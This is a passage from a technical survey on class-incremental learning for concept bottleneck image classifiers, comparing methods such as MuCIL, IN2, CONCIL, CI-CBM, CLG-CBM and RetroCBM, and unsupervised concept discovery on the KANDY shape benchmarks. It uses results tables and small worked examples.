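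Agrawal and colleagues expect the highest ratios when i and j are equal, because new concepts should describe the classes they were introduced with. On CIFAR-100, MuCIL shows this pattern, while the CBM relies mostly on concepts from early tasks. MuCIL also tends to overuse concepts from the last task, similar to how DER probably became biased towards the newest colour names in CLE4EVR.

The ratio only counts how often concepts are active, so a model that marks the wrong concepts from the right task can score well. For the first task, the formula also gives 1 for any model that marks at least one concept, because every concept known at that point was new. High values for the first task's concepts therefore don't show that later classes share them.

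### When replay stores only the labels

Agrawal and colleagues normally use concept replay, so the buffer stores the concept labels of old images as well as their class labels. COOL stores the model's own concept probabilities instead. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues replayed only the class labels, so the concept neurons were trained only on new images. The table gives the results in per cent, with concept linear accuracy computed over all classes and all concepts at the end of the sequence.

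| Dataset | Labels, with concept replay | Labels, without | Concept linear accuracy, with | Concept linear accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 76.5 | 45.1 |
| CUB | 81.4 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 59.0 |

On CUB, removing concept replay lowers label accuracy by 3 points and concept linear accuracy by 65. Label accuracy alone therefore understates how much concept replay helps. Without it, the model still recognises most birds, but the concepts it predicts for them contain little of the information needed to tell the species apart.

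The separate path to the label makes this possible. When MuCIL trains on a stored image of a crow with only its class label, the label loss keeps the sum of the concept vectors close to the text vector for "crow", but it doesn't use the concept neurons and so doesn't constrain them. Training on new species changes the layer behind those neurons, and because all concepts share that layer, every change affects all 312 attributes.

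An ordinary CBM couldn't show such a gap. Its top layer is a linear classifier on the concept scores, so if it gets 78% of the birds right, a newly trained classifier should do about as well. Replaying labels therefore forces a CBM, but not MuCIL, to keep enough information in its concepts to tell the classes apart, although the concepts may still acquire the wrong meanings, as the even digits did in MNAdd-Shortcut.

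CLE4EVR did not settle whether old concepts would survive if they kept appearing in later tasks. In CUB, all the tasks use the same list of attributes, and later species share many of them with earlier ones, yet the concept predictions lost most of their information about species. Further training on an attribute such as "black wings" with new birds apparently doesn't preserve the combination of attributes that distinguishes an old species.

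It is less clear why the loss was so much larger on CUB than on ImageNet-100. CUB has 200 classes instead of 100, and many of its bird species differ in only a few attributes, so small errors in the concepts are more likely to make the model mistake one species for another. In ImageNet-100, a bullfrog and a Komodo dragon remain easy to distinguish even if several concepts are wrong.

A second experiment shows that the labels depend little on the concept neurons. Agrawal and colleagues tried 36 combinations of the weights λ₁ and λ₂, including zero for both, and label accuracy on the birds stayed between 78% and 83%. The table shows three of these combinations, with accuracies in per cent. Text similarity is the average cosine similarity in the grounding loss.

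| λ₁ (concept loss) | λ₂ (grounding loss) | Labels | Concept linear accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 100 | 79 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 82 | 79 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

In the second row, every concept vector matches its name perfectly, but the concept neurons identify only 1% of the birds, compared with 0.5% from guessing among 200 species. These neurons were never trained, so their low accuracy isn't forgetting. It confirms that matching a vector to a name doesn't link that name to the image. The concept vectors contain information about the species, since the label comes from them, but concept linear accuracy measures only the information that reaches the neurons.

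### A retrained classifier can miss a change of meaning

Concept linear accuracy detects lost information, but it doesn't detect concepts that have exchanged meanings. If the neuron for "red belly" starts to respond to blue backs and the neuron for "blue back" to red bellies, the new classifier learns the two weights in the opposite order. Its accuracy stays the same and relationship forgetting is zero, although both neurons now respond to the wrong concept.

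The same is true of any reordering of the 312 attributes, and of any linear mixture that a linear classifier can undo. A low score therefore shows that something is missing, whereas a high score is possible even when concepts no longer match their names. MuCIL's 0.017 on ImageNet-100 means its concepts still distinguish old classes about as well as before, but it isn't evidence that "webbed foot" still refers to webbed feet.

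Experimenters could catch many of these cases by training the classifier once, just after the model learns a task, and applying it later without retraining. If two concepts had exchanged meanings, the old weights would no longer fit and accuracy would drop.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, use this kind of fixed classifier on ordinary image networks. They then fit a linear map from the network's new features back to its old ones and test again. Information that returns after this realignment was still in the network in a different form. They also track individual features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the features down into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Realignment recovered much of what seemed lost. With LwF, on 40 classes split into two tasks, it restored nearly all the units that had appeared to vanish.

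Those units have no human-given names, so the experiment can't show whether a named concept keeps its meaning. But it does show why results from a retrained classifier are optimistic. A "red belly" neuron that now responds to blue backs is wrong for a person who reads the concepts as reasons, even if a linear map could repair it.

The most direct check is to compare each concept neuron's output with the true concept label and compute final concept accuracy, or an F1 score when most concepts are absent. If the labels are correct, this would immediately show whether neurons had exchanged meanings.

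### Concept labels that describe the class

The concept labels in these experiments are often wrong for individual images. Agrawal and colleagues give every image of a class the same concepts because annotating each image would take too much expert time, and they acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. Their concepts for "chair" in CIFAR-100 include a person, an office and a computer, and those for the Komodo dragon in ImageNet-100 include a heat lamp, a fence and a keeper. A model is therefore penalised for correctly finding no computer in an image of a chair.

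Some of the bird labels look worse. The examples list a red belly and red wings for the black-footed albatross, which is a dark brown seabird, and a blue back and brown upperparts for the American crow. Errors this large could come from matching attributes to the wrong species as well as from disagreement between annotators.

Because the class determines all of these concept labels, a model can also take a shortcut by recognising the crow first and then outputting the crow's list, without using its wings or beak. It would get every concept label right, and its concept linear accuracy would be high. Apparent concept forgetting could then partly be the model forgetting which list belongs to which class.

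The same property means that concept replay needs very little extra memory here. A single table listing the concepts for each class replaces separate concept labels for each image in the buffer. Annotations for individual images would take somewhat more memory, but they would preserve information that the class label doesn't contain.

CUB's original annotations of individual photographs are noisy, but they could help distinguish the two explanations. If a crow's wings are hidden in a photograph, a model that recognises concepts from the image should predict their colour with less confidence, while a model that has memorised the crow's list of attributes should predict black wings as confidently as when they are visible.

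## Concepts named by a language model and scored by a vision-language model

In the bird experiments, every crow had the same list of attributes because annotating each photograph would take too much expert time. A *label-free* CBM needs no concept annotations. A language model lists the attributes of each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each attribute describes each image. A crow with hidden wings can then get a lower score for "black wings" than a crow in flight.

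Adding concepts for a new class requires only another request to the language model. But if "webbed feet" is added with the class "goose", when photographs of ducks from an earlier task are no longer available, the model has to learn the concept from geese alone and still apply it to ducks. Agrawal and colleagues could use stored images for this, but the methods described here keep none.

### From a class name to a concept score

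*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced this four-step method, and Javadi and colleagues adapted it to a sequence of tasks in CI-CBM.

1. A language model (GPT-3 in CI-CBM) lists the features that identify each class, the things that usually appear around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter removes long answers, near-copies of class names and near-copies of concepts already on the list.
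2. A vision-language model turns every training image and every concept into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the reference score of that concept for that image.
3. A linear layer on top of a frozen backbone learns to predict these scores from the image's features. It has one unit per concept.
4. A top layer learns the class labels from the units' outputs. A penalty keeps most of its weights at zero, so each class in CI-CBM depends on only 35 to 55 concepts.

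The recipe still requires class labels. Only the concept labels are unnecessary.

In step 3, training maximises a similarity called *cos cubed*. Let q be the list of one unit's outputs over all training images and p the list of reference scores for its concept. Both lists are first shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The similarity is

(q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ · ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image one standard deviation above the mean becomes 1, and an image three standard deviations above it becomes 27. The images that match the concept best therefore dominate the result.

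The quality of the concept list can greatly affect accuracy. Javadi and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, as the source of concepts. Label accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-100, but on the bird dataset, with 20 tasks, it fell from 66.1% to 23.8%. A general database apparently contains little information that distinguishes similar bird species.

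These accuracies, like most in this line of work, are *average incremental accuracies*. The experimenter measures label accuracy on all classes seen so far after each task, then averages these measurements. In the invented accuracy matrix from the beginning, the three values are 80, 87 and 73.3, so the average incremental accuracy is 80.1 and the final accuracy is 73.3. The average is usually higher than the final accuracy because it includes the early tasks, when the model has few classes to confuse.

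### Freezing the old concepts

The simplest way to protect a concept is to stop training it. *Concept-Driven Continual Learning* (Yang, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) does this with a method called IN2, which freezes the weights of the old concepts when a new task arrives and adds units for the new ones. IN2 keeps training the top layer, with a regularisation term.

If the backbone and a unit are both frozen, the unit always gives the same image the same score, so concept forgetting on a fixed test set is exactly zero.

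A concept can be wrong despite this guarantee. Suppose the first task contains mallards and sparrows, and the unit for "webbed feet" learns to respond to green heads. It will always do well on that task's test images. But when a later task adds gulls, the unit will miss their webbed feet, and new data can't correct it. According to Javadi and colleagues, IN2 also adds concepts that are already on the list, so the model could have two units called "webbed feet" that give different outputs for the same gull.

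Freezing also does not determine how the top layer should use a new concept for an old class. The data for the goose task contains no ducks, so nothing in it trains the top layer to connect "webbed feet" to ducks. Training also tends to lower the score for "duck" overall, as it did for the old sums in MNAdd-Seq.

IN2's label accuracy suggests that this happens on a large scale. The table shows Javadi and colleagues' results for IN2 on CIFAR-100, in per cent. The middle column gives, for comparison, the score of a hypothetical model that classifies the newest task's classes perfectly and gets all older ones wrong. With T equal tasks, that score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T.

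| Tasks | Newest classes only | IN2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

IN2 never does better than the imaginary model, and it declines in the same way. Its old concept units can't have changed, so the top layer is probably the cause of the decline.

Yang and colleagues report more favourable results, with IN2 reducing the average forgetting of labels by up to 9.1% compared with methods such as EWC and LwF. The low figures above are unlikely to come from a careless reproduction, since Oikarinen and Weng also co-wrote CI-CBM.

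### Regression that remembers every example

In *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2024) present CONCIL, which computes both the concept layer and the top layer by ridge regression instead of training them gradually. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. CONCIL needs true concept labels for every image, so it isn't label-free.

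With a single feature z and concept labels c, the solution is

w = Σ z·c / (Σ z² + λ)

This formula depends on the images only through two sums. After each task, the method can add the new images' contributions to the sums and delete the images. The resulting weight is exactly what training on all tasks together would give. With many features, the sums become matrices, and CONCIL updates the solution recursively.

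CONCIL's regression retains the effect of earlier labels exactly, even when those labels are wrong. When a concept doesn't belong to a task, CONCIL enters zeros for it. Suppose ten ducks and ten geese all have z = 1 for visible webbing, but "webbed feet" is added as a concept only when the geese arrive. The geese are labeled 1, while the ducks, which arrived earlier, keep their incorrect zeros. With a very small λ, the weight is about 10 / 20 = 0.5, so both birds score about 0.5 for webbed feet. Training on the geese alone would give a weight of about 1.

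Javadi and colleagues tested a similar assumption with CI-CBM. They represented each old class by its average concept scores and entered zeros for any concepts introduced later. Label accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks was 27.2%, compared with 67.8% for the normal method. The zeros are probably not the only cause of the drop, because old concepts also drift in CI-CBM, making the stored averages out of date.

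### Borrowed features for old classes

Two other methods, CLG-CBM and CI-CBM, give the top layer artificial examples of old classes. *Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents CLG-CBM, which uses CLIP's frozen image network as its backbone and selects up to 100 concepts per task from descriptions written by GPT-4o. CI-CBM uses a smaller backbone, usually ResNet-18, and takes its reference scores from SigLIP, a newer vision-language model.

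Both methods store the average feature vector μ of each class. When a new task arrives, they pair each old class p with a similar new class n and create *pseudo-features* for the old class:

pseudo-feature of p = feature of an image of n − μ(n) + μ(p)

CI-CBM pairs classes by the cosine similarity of their averages, while CLG-CBM compares the text vector of the old class's name with the averages of the new classes.

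In an invented example with two features, the stored average for ducks is (4, 1). The new task adds geese, with average (3, 2), and eagles, with average (1, 4). The cosine similarity to ducks is 0.94 for geese and 0.47 for eagles, so CI-CBM selects geese.

| Goose image | Minus goose average | Plus duck average |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, −1) | (4, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | (3, 1) |
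| (4, 2) | (1, 0) | (5, 1) |

The last column contains four artificial ducks. CI-CBM passes them through the current concept layer to get *pseudo-concepts*, and trains the top layer on these together with the real geese and eagles. If the new unit for "webbed feet" has weights (0.1, 0.3), the artificial ducks score 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the geese.

Because the layer is linear, 0.7 is also exactly the average score that the unit would give the real ducks from the deleted training images. Only the spread around that average comes from the geese. The top layer therefore learns fairly accurately how the unit responds to ducks, but nothing about how the unit should respond to them. If the vision-language model would have given the ducks 0.9 as well, the unit scores their feet 0.2 too low, and no data in the goose task can reveal this error.

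Pseudo-concepts greatly improve label accuracy. With them, CI-CBM scores 68.8%, 68.8% and 67.8% on CIFAR-100 with 5, 10 and 20 tasks, compared with 38.0%, 26.3% and 16.9% without them, which is slightly below IN2. Javadi and colleagues found that without pseudo-concepts the weights of the old classes went to zero and their biases became negative, so the model stopped predicting them. CLG-CBM shows a similar pattern. In one experiment that began with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added five at a time, its final accuracy was 11.0% without protection, 69.2% with stored class averages alone and 75.9% with pseudo-features.

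### Distillation protects concepts that labels hardly need

Pseudo-concepts protect the top layer, but the concept layer can still change. CI-CBM keeps training its old units so that they can benefit from new images, and limits their drift with a distillation term that applies the idea of LwF to concepts. Before each task, it records how the old units respond to the new images. It then trains every unit to match the vision-language model's scores, and the old units to match their recorded responses as well.

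Javadi and colleagues tested the units after the last task. For each unit, they found the concepts whose CLIP scores across all test images most closely matched the pattern of the unit's outputs. The unit passed if its own concept was among the five best matches. The table shows the results, in per cent, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The final list has 979 concepts, so a random unit would pass about 0.5% of the time.

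| Tasks | Labels, no distillation | Labels, distillation | Concepts, no distillation | Concepts, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 74.9 |
| 20 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 23.6 | 57.7 |

With 20 tasks, distillation raises label accuracy by 0.8 points and concept accuracy by 34 points, so someone who looked only at label accuracy might reasonably leave distillation out. The result is especially useful because the units were trained on reference scores from SigLIP but tested with CLIP, so the model that supplied the training scores did not also evaluate them.

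The cos-cubed loss may explain why old units drift so badly when tasks are small. In this experiment, each of the 20 later tasks adds only three classes. If all three are furniture, the reference scores for "gills" will be low for every image and differ only by chance. The loss scales these scores to a standard deviation of 1, which magnifies the tiny differences, and the unit for "gills" then learns to reproduce them.

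Distillation doesn't stop the decline either. Concept accuracy drops from 80.6% with 5 tasks to 57.7% with 20. On the bird data, as the number of tasks grows from 4 to 20, label accuracy rises from 62.2% to 66.1% while concept accuracy falls from 78.9% to about 50%.

These tests compare distillation against no protection but not against freezing, so it is still unclear whether letting old units adapt makes them more or less accurate.

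### Learning a concept after the images are gone

Neither freezing nor distillation gives a new concept any evidence from old classes. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* measures how much evidence is lost this way. Across three datasets, an average of 35.7% of the images that the vision-language model matched to concepts introduced in the second task came from earlier classes, so they were no longer available when those concepts were named.

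The paper's method, RetroCBM, recovers this evidence without storing images. It records how each image's features relate to everything the vision-language model could later be asked about that image.

Let z be the image's feature vector from the frozen backbone and u its vector from the vision-language model. A concept j has a text vector e_j, and its reference score for the image is the dot product e_j · u. The unit for concept j should have weights w that minimise

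average of (w · z − e_j · u)² + λ‖w‖²

Multiplying out the square gives

wᵀ S_zz w − 2 wᵀ S_zu e_j + e_jᵀ S_uu e_j + λ‖w‖²

where S_zz is the average of z zᵀ over all images, S_zu the average of z uᵀ, and S_uu the average of u uᵀ. These averages are called *moments*. The minimum is at

w = (S_zz + λI)⁻¹ S_zu e_j

The formula no longer contains the individual images. None of the moments depends on the concept, so RetroCBM can compute them while the duck photographs are available, delete the photographs, and insert the text vector for "webbed feet" years later. It gets the same weights as ridge regression on every image from every task.

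A small example shows the arithmetic. There is one feature z, and u has two entries.

| Duck image | z | u |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average of z² is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The average of z·u is (1.1, 1.0). RetroCBM stores these numbers and deletes the images.

Later, the concept "webbed feet" is added, with the text vector (0.8, 0.6). If the images were still available, their reference scores would be 0.96 and 1.00, and the average of z times the score would be (0.96 + 2.00) / 2 = 1.48. The stored numbers give the same result, since 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.48.

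Two goose images have z = 1 and z = 3, with reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Their average z² is 5, and their average of z times the score is 1.65. With λ = 0.5, geese alone would give a weight of 1.65 / 5.5 = 0.30. With ducks and geese counting equally, the averages become 3.75 and 1.565, and the weight is 1.565 / 4.25 = 0.37. The duck images therefore affect the weight for a concept that nobody had named when they were taken.

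CONCIL also keeps sums that give an exact solution, but its sums include the concept labels, which must exist when the images arrive. RetroCBM stores u instead and can use it to compute the score for any concept added later. This works because the score is linear in u and the loss is quadratic. It would not work with cos cubed, because the cube of a score depends on more than the stored moments. The backbone and the vision-language model must also stay frozen, because if either changed, the stored moments would describe features that no longer exist.

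An experiment on three datasets confirmed the algebraic result. After ten tasks, RetroCBM's concept weights matched those from full replay, which keeps every image, to within a relative error of 10⁻¹².

### Do the old images get the new concept?

The RetroCBM experiments measure the effect on old classes with *old-image recall*. For each concept introduced late, the vision-language model selects the 10% of old-class test images that best match the concept, and the concept unit selects the 10% it scores highest. Recall is the share of the vision-language model's selections that the concept unit also selects. Random selection would give an average recall of 10%.

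On the bird data with ten tasks, CI-CBM recovers 23.0% of the matches, while RetroCBM and full replay each recover 48.5%. RetroCBM's result is mathematically guaranteed to equal that of full replay. Full replay has every image available, so forgetting can't explain why it still misses more than half of the matches. The remaining error comes from using one linear unit on ResNet-18 features to imitate a much larger network.

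When a concept improves, the top layer, which predicts labels from concept scores, also has to be updated for the old classes. RetroCBM recomputes this layer from stored averages too. Each class's average feature vector gives its average score on every current concept, and S_zz gives the average products of pairs of concept scores. These are enough to compute the squared label loss over all past images exactly, so the method doesn't need artificial examples of old classes.

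Two ablations separate the benefits. In the first, recomputing the old classes' weights instead of freezing them raised accuracy on those classes by 8 to 19 points across nine settings. The second recomputed the top layer in both versions, but in one it limited each class to the concepts that existed when the class arrived. With ten tasks, letting classes use later concepts as well raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the bird dataset and 6.6 on an aircraft dataset. This is the most direct evidence that failing to apply new concepts to old classes harms label accuracy as well as explanations.

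The table compares average incremental accuracy (in per cent) on the bird dataset with ten tasks. All results are from the same set of experiments, in which MuCIL had 500 stored images.

| Method | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| IN2 | 20.4 |
| CONCIL | 51.7 |
| MuCIL | 65.0 |
| CI-CBM | 69.0 |
| RetroCBM | 74.2 |

Across all 16 combinations of dataset and number of tasks, RetroCBM's average was 18.1% higher than CI-CBM's in relative terms. The largest gap was 23.1 points, on aircraft with 20 tasks. CONCIL scored lower here than the 61.3% that Javadi and colleagues quote from its original paper, so its rank is less certain than the gap suggests.

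### A classifier that profits from concept errors

Better concepts don't guarantee that the top layer uses only their intended meaning. In the pseudo-feature example, the unit for "webbed feet" gives ducks an average score of 0.7 and geese 0.9, although the reference score for both is 0.9. The top layer can use this error to distinguish ducks from geese.

Suppose the weight of "webbed feet" is 3 for goose and −2 for duck, and the goose score starts 4 points behind. The margin in favour of goose is then 5 × concept score − 4. A typical goose gets 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 and a typical duck gets 5 × 0.7 − 4 = −0.5, so the model classifies both correctly. With the reference scores, both would get 0.5, and the model would misclassify the duck as a goose. The duck's correct label therefore depends on an incorrect concept score, and a person reading the explanation would conclude that the duck's feet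 look less webbed than the goose's.

This is a form of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. RetroCBM discourages it with a penalty. For two classes k and l, let Δw be the difference between their concept weights, and let δ be the difference between an image's predicted and reference concept scores. Replacing the reference scores with the predicted ones shifts the margin between the classes by

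Δw · δ

In the example, the shift for the duck is 5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −1. RetroCBM penalises the average square of this shift over all images seen so far, which it can again compute from the stored moments. The penalty applies only to pairs of classes with similar concept scores and counts the closest pairs most heavily. An error in a concept that has the same weight for both classes adds nothing to the penalty, because it can't change which class scores higher.

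A weak penalty makes similar classes swap places less often when predicted scores replace reference scores, and it hardly affects accuracy. On the birds, a strong penalty roughly halved the number of swaps but lowered label accuracy by about 12 points. Some of that loss may come from weights that were useful for legitimate reasons, but the drop still suggests that a fair part of the model's accuracy on similar birds depends on errors in its concepts.

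A case study shows an error that the standard method does not correct. The concept "yellow crown" first appears in the fourth task. On a photograph of a prothonotary warbler, which has a yellow crown, the concept's unit adds 1.82 points to the margin over the hooded warbler, and the model identifies the species correctly. On a photograph of a hooded warbler, the unit responds even more strongly and wrongly adds 1.92 points in favour of the prothonotary warbler. Hooded warblers have a bright yellow face, so the unit may be responding to yellow anywhere on the head.

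### Which methods measure their concepts?

All five methods promise concepts that people can read, but they differ widely in how they check them.

| Method | Label scores | Evidence about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IN2 | Accuracy and forgetting | A picture of top-layer weights |
| CONCIL | Accuracy and forgetting | Accuracy and forgetting over the tasks |
| CLG-CBM | Accuracy | Charts for selected images and classes |
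| CI-CBM | Accuracy and forgetting | Agreement with CLIP after the last task |
| RetroCBM | Accuracy | Recall on old images; human colour labels for birds |

Only Lai and colleagues report concept forgetting in the ordinary sense, measuring concept accuracy as tasks arrive, because they have true concept labels. This is harder to measure for the label-free methods, which lack such labels, though CI-CBM's agreement with CLIP could be computed after every task with little extra work.

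Pictures of weights are weak evidence that concepts are stable. Yu and colleagues show the seven concepts that contribute most to the flower *gazania* after the first task and after the last. Four are on both lists, which they take as a sign of stable, interpretable concepts. The overlap shows that the top layer still relies on the same units, but not that those units still respond to what their names describe. One of the four is "fits comfortably within the palm of an adult hand", which a close-up of a flower can't show. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes produces descriptions that aren't visual.

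Yang and colleagues come closer to testing whether units keep their meaning in IG-CL, a companion to IN2 that works on ordinary networks. They use a separate tool to name what individual units respond to, then check whether the names stay the same after later tasks. For IN2 itself, they show only how much each concept contributes to a class.

Because RetroCBM exactly matches full replay, the order of the tasks has no effect on its final concept units. But a unit's accuracy on ducks could still fall between the first task and the tenth, because a single set of weights has to fit more and more classes. The experiments don't measure such drops for individual concepts, apart from a few scores in the warbler case study.

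### The reference can be wrong too

A label-free model is trained to match a vision-language model's concept scores. If SigLIP gives a high score for "yellow crown" to any bird with yellow on its head, a model that matches SigLIP perfectly will do the same, and these scores will be counted as correct when SigLIP is the reference. Javadi and colleagues list incorrect links between concepts and classes among CI-CBM's limitations, and they don't know whether training or the vision-language model causes them.

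RetroCBM tests its units against human annotations of bird colour attributes that were added to the concept list late. Mean average precision, which is higher when a unit ranks birds with the attribute above birds without it, rose from only 18.5% with the current task's images alone to 21.3% with the stored moments.

The other measure compares photographs of the *same* species. It is the probability that a unit scores a bird with the attribute higher than one without it, so chance is 50%. The units reached 49.0% without the stored moments and 53.2% with them, so they contain almost no information about which individual photographs show the attribute. This fits the suspicion that concept units often recognise the species and then reproduce what is typical of it. Even a good unit might not score very high, because CUB's annotations are noisy and birds of one species differ little in colour,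 but it should score well above 53.2%.

Label accuracy doesn't reveal poor reference scores either. When Javadi and colleagues added random noise as strong as the signal to the scores before training, label accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%. They rightly interpret this as robustness, but it also means that a model can keep its label accuracy when its teacher is unreliable.

Continual learning is supposed to test whether a system can acquire new knowledge, but a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already seen many birds before it is trained on the first "new" species. Javadi and colleagues raise this objection to methods that depend on large pretrained networks. In a second set of experiments, they trained the backbone from scratch on the first task, which contained 40 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes, and then froze it. Accuracy was 60% to 62%, compared with 68% to 69% for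 the pretrained backbone, though the two used different splits of the classes.

This answers only half of the objection, because the concept scores still come from SigLIP, the teacher model, which was trained on images of webbed feet even if the student was not.

The problem is clearest in CLG-CBM, where CLIP is both the backbone and the teacher. If v is CLIP's vector for an image and t is its vector for "webbed feet", the reference score is t · v. The concept unit computes w · v from the same v, so setting w equal to t reproduces the reference score for every image without any training. The unit can drift from the reference score only because training on class labels also changes w. Freezing each unit's w at its text vector would prevent concept forgetting completely, at least as measured against CLIP.

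The objection matters less for someone who wants a small model that can run without the large one. RetroCBM's learned layers take up about 2 MiB after ten tasks on the bird images, and keeping such a model accurate as classes arrive is an engineering problem in its own right. The objection matters much more for concepts that the vision-language model hasn't learned, such as a newly described sign on an x-ray. RetroCBM could insert the sign's name into its formula and compute an exact answer from its stored moments, but that answer would reproduce whatever the vision-language model associates with those words.

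## Discovering concepts without concept labels

Label-free CBMs still get their concepts from a language model and a vision-language model. *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Discovery* (Lorello, Lippi and Melacci, 2024) uses neither. Its network receives images and yes-or-no answers, one task after another, with no list of concepts and no prior knowledge. The meanings of its 30 concept units are learned rather than specified in advance, so it is harder to say what forgetting a concept would be.

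### Two sequences of shape puzzles

The images show simple coloured shapes. In the first sequence, KANDY-1, early tasks introduce single properties and later tasks combine them.

| Tasks | A "yes" image shows |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | A triangle; a square; a circle |
| 4–9 | A red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow object |
| 10–13 | A red triangle furthest to the right, among other objects |
| 14–15 | A triangle and a square of the same colour; three objects in the order A, B, A |
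| 16–20 | A stylised house, car, tower, wagon or traffic light |

Each task has 100 images, half of them for training. Some "no" images in task 10 have a red triangle on the left, so a network can't solve the task just by detecting a red triangle anywhere in the image.

KANDY-2 has 26 tasks with 200 images each. The tasks start with the number of objects and their alignment, move on to shapes and colours, and end with comparisons such as "all objects have the same colour".

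Concepts return after gaps of different lengths, so a network that has lost a concept should do poorly on a later task that needs it. In KANDY-1, four tasks in a row use the red triangle. Task 5 is about green, which no rule names again until the traffic light in task 20, although three tasks in between compare colours. In KANDY-2, the rules of tasks 9, 11 and 19 use squares.

The images also have annotations for 11 concepts in KANDY-1 (three shapes, six colours and two sizes) and 17 in KANDY-2. Lorello and colleagues use them only to evaluate the finished network.

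### Treating concepts as bit strings

The network is a concept embedding model, a CBM variant with a less strict bottleneck. For each concept it computes an activation c between 0 and 1 and two vectors of 12 numbers, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The top layer receives the mixture c · v⁺ + (1 − c) · v⁻. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information that the activation lacks, much as MuCIL's concept vectors do. The top layer has a separate output for each task, and the network is told which task each image belongs to.

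Without concept labels, something else has to shape the activations. Lorello and colleagues treat the 30 activations as a soft bit string. The Hamming distance between two bit strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so 1010 and 1001 are 2 apart. For activations between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute differences serves as a soft version:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_n − b_n|

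Training then uses triples of images from the same task. The anchor A and the positive P have the same answer, and the negative N has the other one. The triplet loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0)

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is by at least a margin m. Lorello and colleagues tried margins of 1 and 4.

Here is an invented triple with four units and a margin of 1.

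| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Distance from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 |

The loss is 1.3 − 1.7 + 1 = 0.6. Only bits 3 and 4 affect it, because bits 1 and 2 are the same in the positive and the negative, so changing them in the anchor changes both distances equally. If training moves bits 3 and 4 to 0.75 and 0.25, the distances become 1.0 and 2.0 and the loss is zero.

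A margin of 4 requires the positive and negative to differ in at least four bits. In the task "red or not", the network would then have to spread a single property over at least four units, which is a problem if each unit is meant to represent one concept.

The loss also pulls together any two "no" images, even if one shows a blue square and the other a yellow circle. Lorello and colleagues describe the loss as a soft preference, because images with the same answer need to share only the concepts that matter for the task.

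### A buffer that rewrites itself

The replay buffer holds 200 images, each stored with its task, its answer and its concept activations, rounded to 0 or 1. This is a form of concept replay, but the network learned the stored concepts without concept labels.

During a new task, the network processes buffered images again to get fresh activations for the anchors. The positives and negatives are the stored bit strings, which stay fixed during that step, so only the anchor moves. The full loss is

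label loss on new images + λ_r · label loss on buffered images + (λ_h / 2) · (triplet loss on new images + triplet loss on buffered images)

where λ_r and λ_h set the weights. After every epoch, which is one pass through the task's training images, the network recomputes all the bit strings in the buffer. Lorello and colleagues do this to keep the strings from becoming outdated.

The buffer is small in absolute terms but large relative to KANDY-1, which has only 1,000 training images. It could hold about 5% of KANDY-2's training images.

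### Learning in sequence gave concepts that fit the tasks better

Lorello and colleagues compared this training with *joint* training on all tasks at once. They used three backbones: a small convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch, a pretrained ResNet-50, and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT). Each result is an average over five runs.

Their main concept measure is the *task alignment score*. It groups the test images into clusters with similar concept activations and checks whether the images in each cluster have the same answer. It repeats this for every number of clusters, from two up to one per image, and averages the results. A cluster with one image can have only one answer, so even random concepts would score roughly 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

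The table shows final label accuracy in per cent and task alignment on the same scale. Random guessing would get 50% of the labels right.

| Sequence | Backbone | Labels, in sequence | Labels, joint | Task alignment, in sequence | Task alignment, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KANDY-1 | CNN | 65 | 62 | 79 | 65 |
| KANDY-1 | ResNet-50 | 73 | 70 | 76 | 68 |
| KANDY-1 | ViT | 69 | 68 | 81 | 60 |
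| KANDY-2 | CNN | 69 | 70 | 82 | 50 |
| KANDY-2 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 79 | 78 | 57 |
| KANDY-2 | ViT | 75 | 76 | 82 | 63 |

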